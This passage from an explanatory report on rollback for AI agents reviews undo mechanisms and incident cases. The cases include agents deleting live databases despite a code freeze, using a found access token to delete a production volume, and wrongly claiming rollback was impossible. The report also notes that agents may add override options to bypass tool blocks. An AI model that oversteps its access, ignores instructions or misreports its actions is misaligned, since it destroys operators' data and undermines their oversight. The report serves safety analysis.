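Interleaving also makes it harder to decide what to undo. Suppose agent A mistakenly reserves 300 of a shop's 400 chairs, and agent B sees only 100 available and orders more from the factory. Releasing the reservation corrects A's mistake but leaves B's unnecessary order. Undoing everything since the reservation would also reverse other agents' unrelated work. Zheng and colleagues list a Cursor user's report that undoing one agent's changes also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

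*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording what each task reads and writes. The system could then undo only A's reservation and the tasks that relied on it. The record would flag B's order as a problem, but the factory may already have started making the chairs. The paper also notes that earlier research on coordinated rollback covers databases and cloud applications separately, but not a single agent's changes across a mix of systems.

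### How few systems offer rollback

Researchers have paid little attention to these problems. The June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 127 with updating it, but only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

Even that 6% combines three different abilities: restoring the agent's stored information, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The survey gives no separate figure for outside effects but describes that kind of rollback as rarer still. It is intended as a map of the field rather than a complete census. It also covers research, so it can't show what share of commercial agents offer an undo.

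The survey also points out that an operator can't repair the damage from bad stored information without knowing which actions relied on it. If an agent stored the wrong bank details for a supplier in March and someone notices in May, correcting the details is easy. But finding every payment that used them requires a record linking each payment to the stored details, and few systems keep one.

### Effect logs and a single layer for all calls

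Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that survives when the agent goes back to a checkpoint. Their design, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools. After a restoration, a second language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. There are three possible responses:

- If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the original reply without repeating the action.
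- If an important detail has changed, such as the recipient, it blocks the request and shows the earlier entry. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
- If the request would reuse a spent approval, it warns the agent before making the call.

This would stop Bob's second payment, but Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence when they published the design. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deceived by an attacker. It might also be unable to tell a repeated payment from a second $500 that the company owes Bob. A crash between the payment and the log entry would recreate the original problem. Logging the intention first would at least show the operator that a payment might have gone out, but the operator would still need to ask the bank whether it had.

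A log is complete only if every action passes through the software that keeps it. Tallam proposes a shared layer that can intervene at seven points in an agent's run, from forming a plan to recording the result. Because the layer tracks the whole session, it can block outside messages after the agent has read a confidential file. Rollback is the most demanding of the six responses the layer can make, because it requires tools that support compensating actions.

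Tallam has tested the part that makes decisions, but not the full system with a live agent. Even a complete layer could check only the calls that pass through it. A script with its own internet connection could bypass it. A request that does pass through may not indicate all its effects; for example, a request to change a delivery date may not indicate that the shop's software will email the customer.

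### Limits and isolation

Limits on amount and rate can contain effects that nobody anticipated. If an agent can send ten emails an hour and someone checks every two hours, at most 20 mistaken emails can go out between checks. A $600 daily limit would have blocked Bob's second $500 payment even if nobody had recognised it as a duplicate. The system has to keep the running total outside the agent's checkpoint, or a rollback will reset it. Limits don't help when a single email can disclose the secret, unless the limit is zero.

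Isolation makes the agent's own state easier to restore. In Wu and colleagues' tests, E2B, which saves an isolated machine's files and memory together, had no missing or inconsistent internal state. But 55 of its 347 runs still had a mismatch with the outside world. Cutting the machine off from the network would prevent most outside effects, including most of the useful ones. An operator can hold messages and payments until they pass a check, but the same limits on rollback apply once they are sent.

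### Undo buttons that promise too much

An undo button can cause a new mistake by hiding the effects it can't reverse. Suppose an agent emails the wrong customer and the operator clicks "Undo". The customer's status goes back to "not contacted", but the email is still in her inbox. The next agent sees the status and emails her again. A more accurate label would be "Restore status", with a note that the email has gone out and an option to draft a correction.

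L3M works out how reversible a tool is from the kinds of effect the tool can have. A developer can declare the tool less reversible than this, but if they declare it more reversible, the software won't start. This prevents some false claims of reversibility, but it depends on someone having listed the tool's effects correctly.

Yang and colleagues designed the rollback window in TaskVM, the system in *Task-State Governance*, to show users in advance which steps it can restore, mark effects it can't automatically compensate for, and lock irreversible items with an explanation. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. The two comparison agents restored it in none of their trials because they had no restore command.

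Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise agents with both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. They replayed recorded runs to keep the agents' behaviour the same. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.6 with TaskVM and 4.6 with chat, and their trust at 5.5 and 4.4. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, compared with two using chat.

By the end of the task, participants' own interventions had succeeded in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface. The researchers treat this as a check that neither version of the test was easier, not as evidence that the interfaces work equally well. Still, people felt more in control without correcting more errors. The study compared whole interfaces, so it can't show whether the warnings about irreversible actions made anyone more careful.

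## What incidents of agent-caused loss show

Since mid-2025, several people have published detailed accounts of agents deleting their live databases or working files. The accounts show which safeguards were missing. In three cases, someone recovered data that had seemed lost.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service where people describe a program and an agent writes it. According to his company, SaaStr, he had told the agent to change nothing, an order known as a code freeze, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles from the live database.

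The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The development and live versions of the app also shared a database, so the agent's experiments ran on the real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY quotes Lemkin as saying he tried it anyway and it worked. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback includes database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, which may explain the false answer. An operator should therefore check the documentation or run a test to find out what can be undone, rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

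According to the guide, the rollback covers the "development environment". The live records were part of that environment only because the development and live versions shared a database. Sharing the database exposed the live records, but it may also have helped the rollback restore them. Once the databases are separate, the live one needs its own way to be restored.

Lemkin says he recovered the data, but according to a news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025).

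### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the blogger alexeyondata, is the most detailed first-hand account. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from his course platform, DataTalks.Club, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He managed both with Terraform, which sets up servers from a written description and lists everything it has created in a *state file*. That file was on his old computer.

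1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing system as if it didn't exist and began creating a second one. He noticed and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
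4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to finish. This seemed logical to him, so he didn't stop it.
5. The command deleted the live database, the servers and the automatic snapshots.

A person was watching in this case, but he judged the command by the agent's explanation. To see the danger, he would have needed to know which state file the command would use.

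The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He could see no snapshots, but AWS support staff found one and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He lost a day of service and now pays about 10% more for AWS because he upgraded his support plan to get a faster response.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. Founder Jer Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at the cloud company Railway. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request. The volume held the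 live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's API did not require confirmation. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands, but that rule mentioned only Git commands. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, though no one disputes that the agent sent the deletion request.

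The volume's backups were lost with it, so Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Clients who had joined since that copy was made were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

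Crane wrote his account before Railway found the data. He announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms the request and the recovery. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but a deletion made through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab says the request made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't specify which copy Railway restored.

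Crane says nobody could limit what a Railway token was allowed to do. But Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens restricted to one project or environment, although its website didn't make the option obvious. A token restricted to the test environment would have prevented this deletion.

Railway staff already knew that deleting a volume through the API had no undo. Eleven days earlier, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API request and asked whether Railway had any backup of its own (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent but didn't mention disaster backups, so it is unclear whether Railway could have recovered that customer's data too.

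### A live database used as scratch space, July 2026

In late July 2026, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a program for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma needs a "shadow database" for this, a disposable database that it empties before each comparison. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied the live database.

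Prisma emptied all 22 tables without a confirmation prompt, since emptying a shadow database is routine. It then rebuilt the structure from outdated files that lacked two of the tables. The command's name, `migrate diff`, suggests a read-only operation. The developer had not limited access or set up a confirmation step, and the damage occurred about ten minutes into the session.

The agent stopped and reported what it had done. The site, which was not a critical service, lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Backups covered only part of the lost data, but the developer had other copies of some of it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt. The details come from the developer's Reddit post.

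### 48,218 files in 103 seconds, September 2026

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports, based on a now-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last required the agent to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the original files.

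According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent wrote its own clean-up script, which didn't recognise the pointers. The script followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, though only some 7,300 were meant to be removed. It deleted around 470 original files a second, so a user who pressed "stop" after five seconds would still have lost more than 2,300.

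The script also deleted the data Git needed to restore the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. It is unclear whether the developer had another copy.

### The Swedish television edit, October 2026

On 14 October 2026, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. Anonymous sources said the production company had given the agent access to its server and that hundreds of days of work were lost (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI.

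*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors are reassembling the season for release in 2027.

TV4 has a reputation to protect, but nobody has published evidence for the anonymous claim. The case is therefore better treated as a failed backup than as an accident caused by an agent.

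### The cases compared

| Case | What did the damage | Available undo | Why it worked or failed | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Destructive commands on a shared database | The platform's rollback | Worked once Lemkin ignored the agent's advice | The customer's; the company confirms the deletion |
| DataTalks.Club | One command based on the wrong state file | A snapshot only AWS could see | Worked after 24 hours with help from AWS | The customer's |
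| PocketOS | One API request | An old backup, then Railway's recovery | The old backup lacked three months of data; Railway later recovered the rest | Both the customer's and Railway's |
| July database | A comparison that emptied the live database | Partial backups and other copies | Worked for most of the content | The developer's |
| September files | A script that followed pointers | Git, in the same project | Failed because the script deleted Git's stored data | The developer's, since deleted |
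| Television edit | A deletion, reportedly by a person | A backup and the raw footage | The backup failed, but editors can repeat the work | TV4's, against anonymous sources |

In the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the first reports that the data was gone were wrong. Crane and alexeyondata could not restore their databases themselves, but their cloud providers could. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, both deletions would be closer to R3, where recovery needs outside help, than to R4, but a customer who doesn't know whether that help will come can't rely on it.

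### Backups that go with the data

Suppose the live data and its backup each have a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If whatever destroys the data always destroys the backup too, the chance is 1%, a hundred times higher.

Several of the backups in these cases were of the second kind. The Terraform command removed the database and its snapshots together. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The September script had access to Git's stored copies. The copies that saved DataTalks.Club and PocketOS survived because the cloud companies kept them where the customer's deletion request didn't remove them. An operator can get the same protection by keeping a copy under a separate account whose credentials the agent never has.

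A separate copy of the data helps only if it can be restored. The owner of DataTalks.Club admits he had never fully tested a restoration. Crane learned how old his newest usable backup was only after he needed it, and TV4 learned only after the edit was gone that its backup had failed. A test restoration could have revealed each problem while the original data still existed.

### Test work that could reach live data

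In all five cases involving agents, work that should have been confined to a test or a clean-up reached live data through a shared database, an old state file, a powerful token, a wrong address or a set of folder pointers. Rules for handling live data don't help when an agent mistakes it for test data.

Instructions were the main barrier to deletion in three of the cases: Lemkin's freeze, the rules given to PocketOS's agent and the September developer's request to leave the originals alone. The agents were still able to delete data despite them. If the agent's account had been able to write only to the test copy, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

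These mistakes did much more damage because the deletions were immediate. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and the owners in the February, July and September cases also found out soon afterwards. Even a one-hour delay before permanent deletion would probably have been long enough to prevent the loss in all four cases. A delay would help less with subtler mistakes, because they are harder to notice than the deletion of a whole database, which stops the service from working.

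### What the companies changed

After the Replit deletion, Masad announced separate development and live databases. SaaStr reports that, by default, the agent can now work only on the development database. Replit also added a mode for planning without making changes, introduced one-click restoration and gave the agent access to the rollback documentation. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

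Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make each token's scope clearer. Abdelwahab points out that many scripts relied on the API acting immediately, which may be why the API had lacked the website's delay.

In August 2026, a support reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) told a customer that nobody could shorten the 48-hour deletion delay, even on request. That stops an agent from skipping the delay, but it also stops a customer from quickly removing data that should never have been there. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw the volume still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake and move on to a more drastic command, unless the response to its delete command,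 like the placeholders for staged actions, made clear that the deletion was pending.

Prisma removed the dangerous operations. Two days after the July accident, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explained that Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command to reset a database. The company had already been developing the new version under another name, so the accident illustrates the reason for the change but probably didn't cause it. Prisma 8 also refuses to change a database that isn't in the exact state the change was written for, which guards against using the wrong address.

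Madden argues that warnings don't work on agents. When a database tool blocks a risky command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. An approval in Prisma 8 covers only the deletions listed in the current plan, whereas the older override allowed any data loss that followed.

These changes protect only the routes the companies control. Madden accepts that no tool can stop an agent with the database password from connecting directly. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, and says an agent can't "go rogue" through it. PocketOS's agent used a token it had found on the computer, so it could have bypassed that connection. The delay on the API is the stronger protection because it applies however the request arrives.

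The owner of DataTalks.Club made the most thorough changes to his backups. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, and has turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then switches the copy off and keeps it until the next night's test succeeds. This test shows only that the backup can be restored and one table can be read, so checking several tables against expected totals would be a better test.

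He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. This gives up most of the speed that undo is supposed to allow, but with tested backups he could probably let an agent make some of the smaller changes again.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

The security company Cyera says its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases. Nobody has a reliable count of the comparable actions agents took in the same period, so the cases can't be turned into a failure rate. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents took a million such actions, and about one in 5.3 million if they took a billion. Because of this, and because Cyera sells products for controlling agents, the collection is more useful for finding cases to investigate than for estimating risk.

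The number of failures is just as uncertain. Someone who restores a file in seconds has little reason to write about it, so published cases probably exaggerate how often undo fails. Companies may also keep quiet about serious losses. Every case here is a deletion, which the owner notices quickly. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, nothing goes missing and the operator may have no reason to look, so such disclosures could be much more common than the published cases suggest.

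The cases also don't show which models are safest. Four of the five involved Claude, but that may only reflect how many programmers use it. A user of Google's Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported a similar database loss in *Critical Bug Report*. Comparing agents with people would also require figures that nobody has published. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume in April apparently wasn't using an agent, and TV4 says a person deleted its edit.

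Cloud companies could produce better figures from their own records. Railway emails a restoration link when someone schedules a volume for deletion, so it could report how many customers use the link and how many of those deletions came from agents. These figures would give a rate for at least one kind of mistake, and they would count recoveries that never reach the news.
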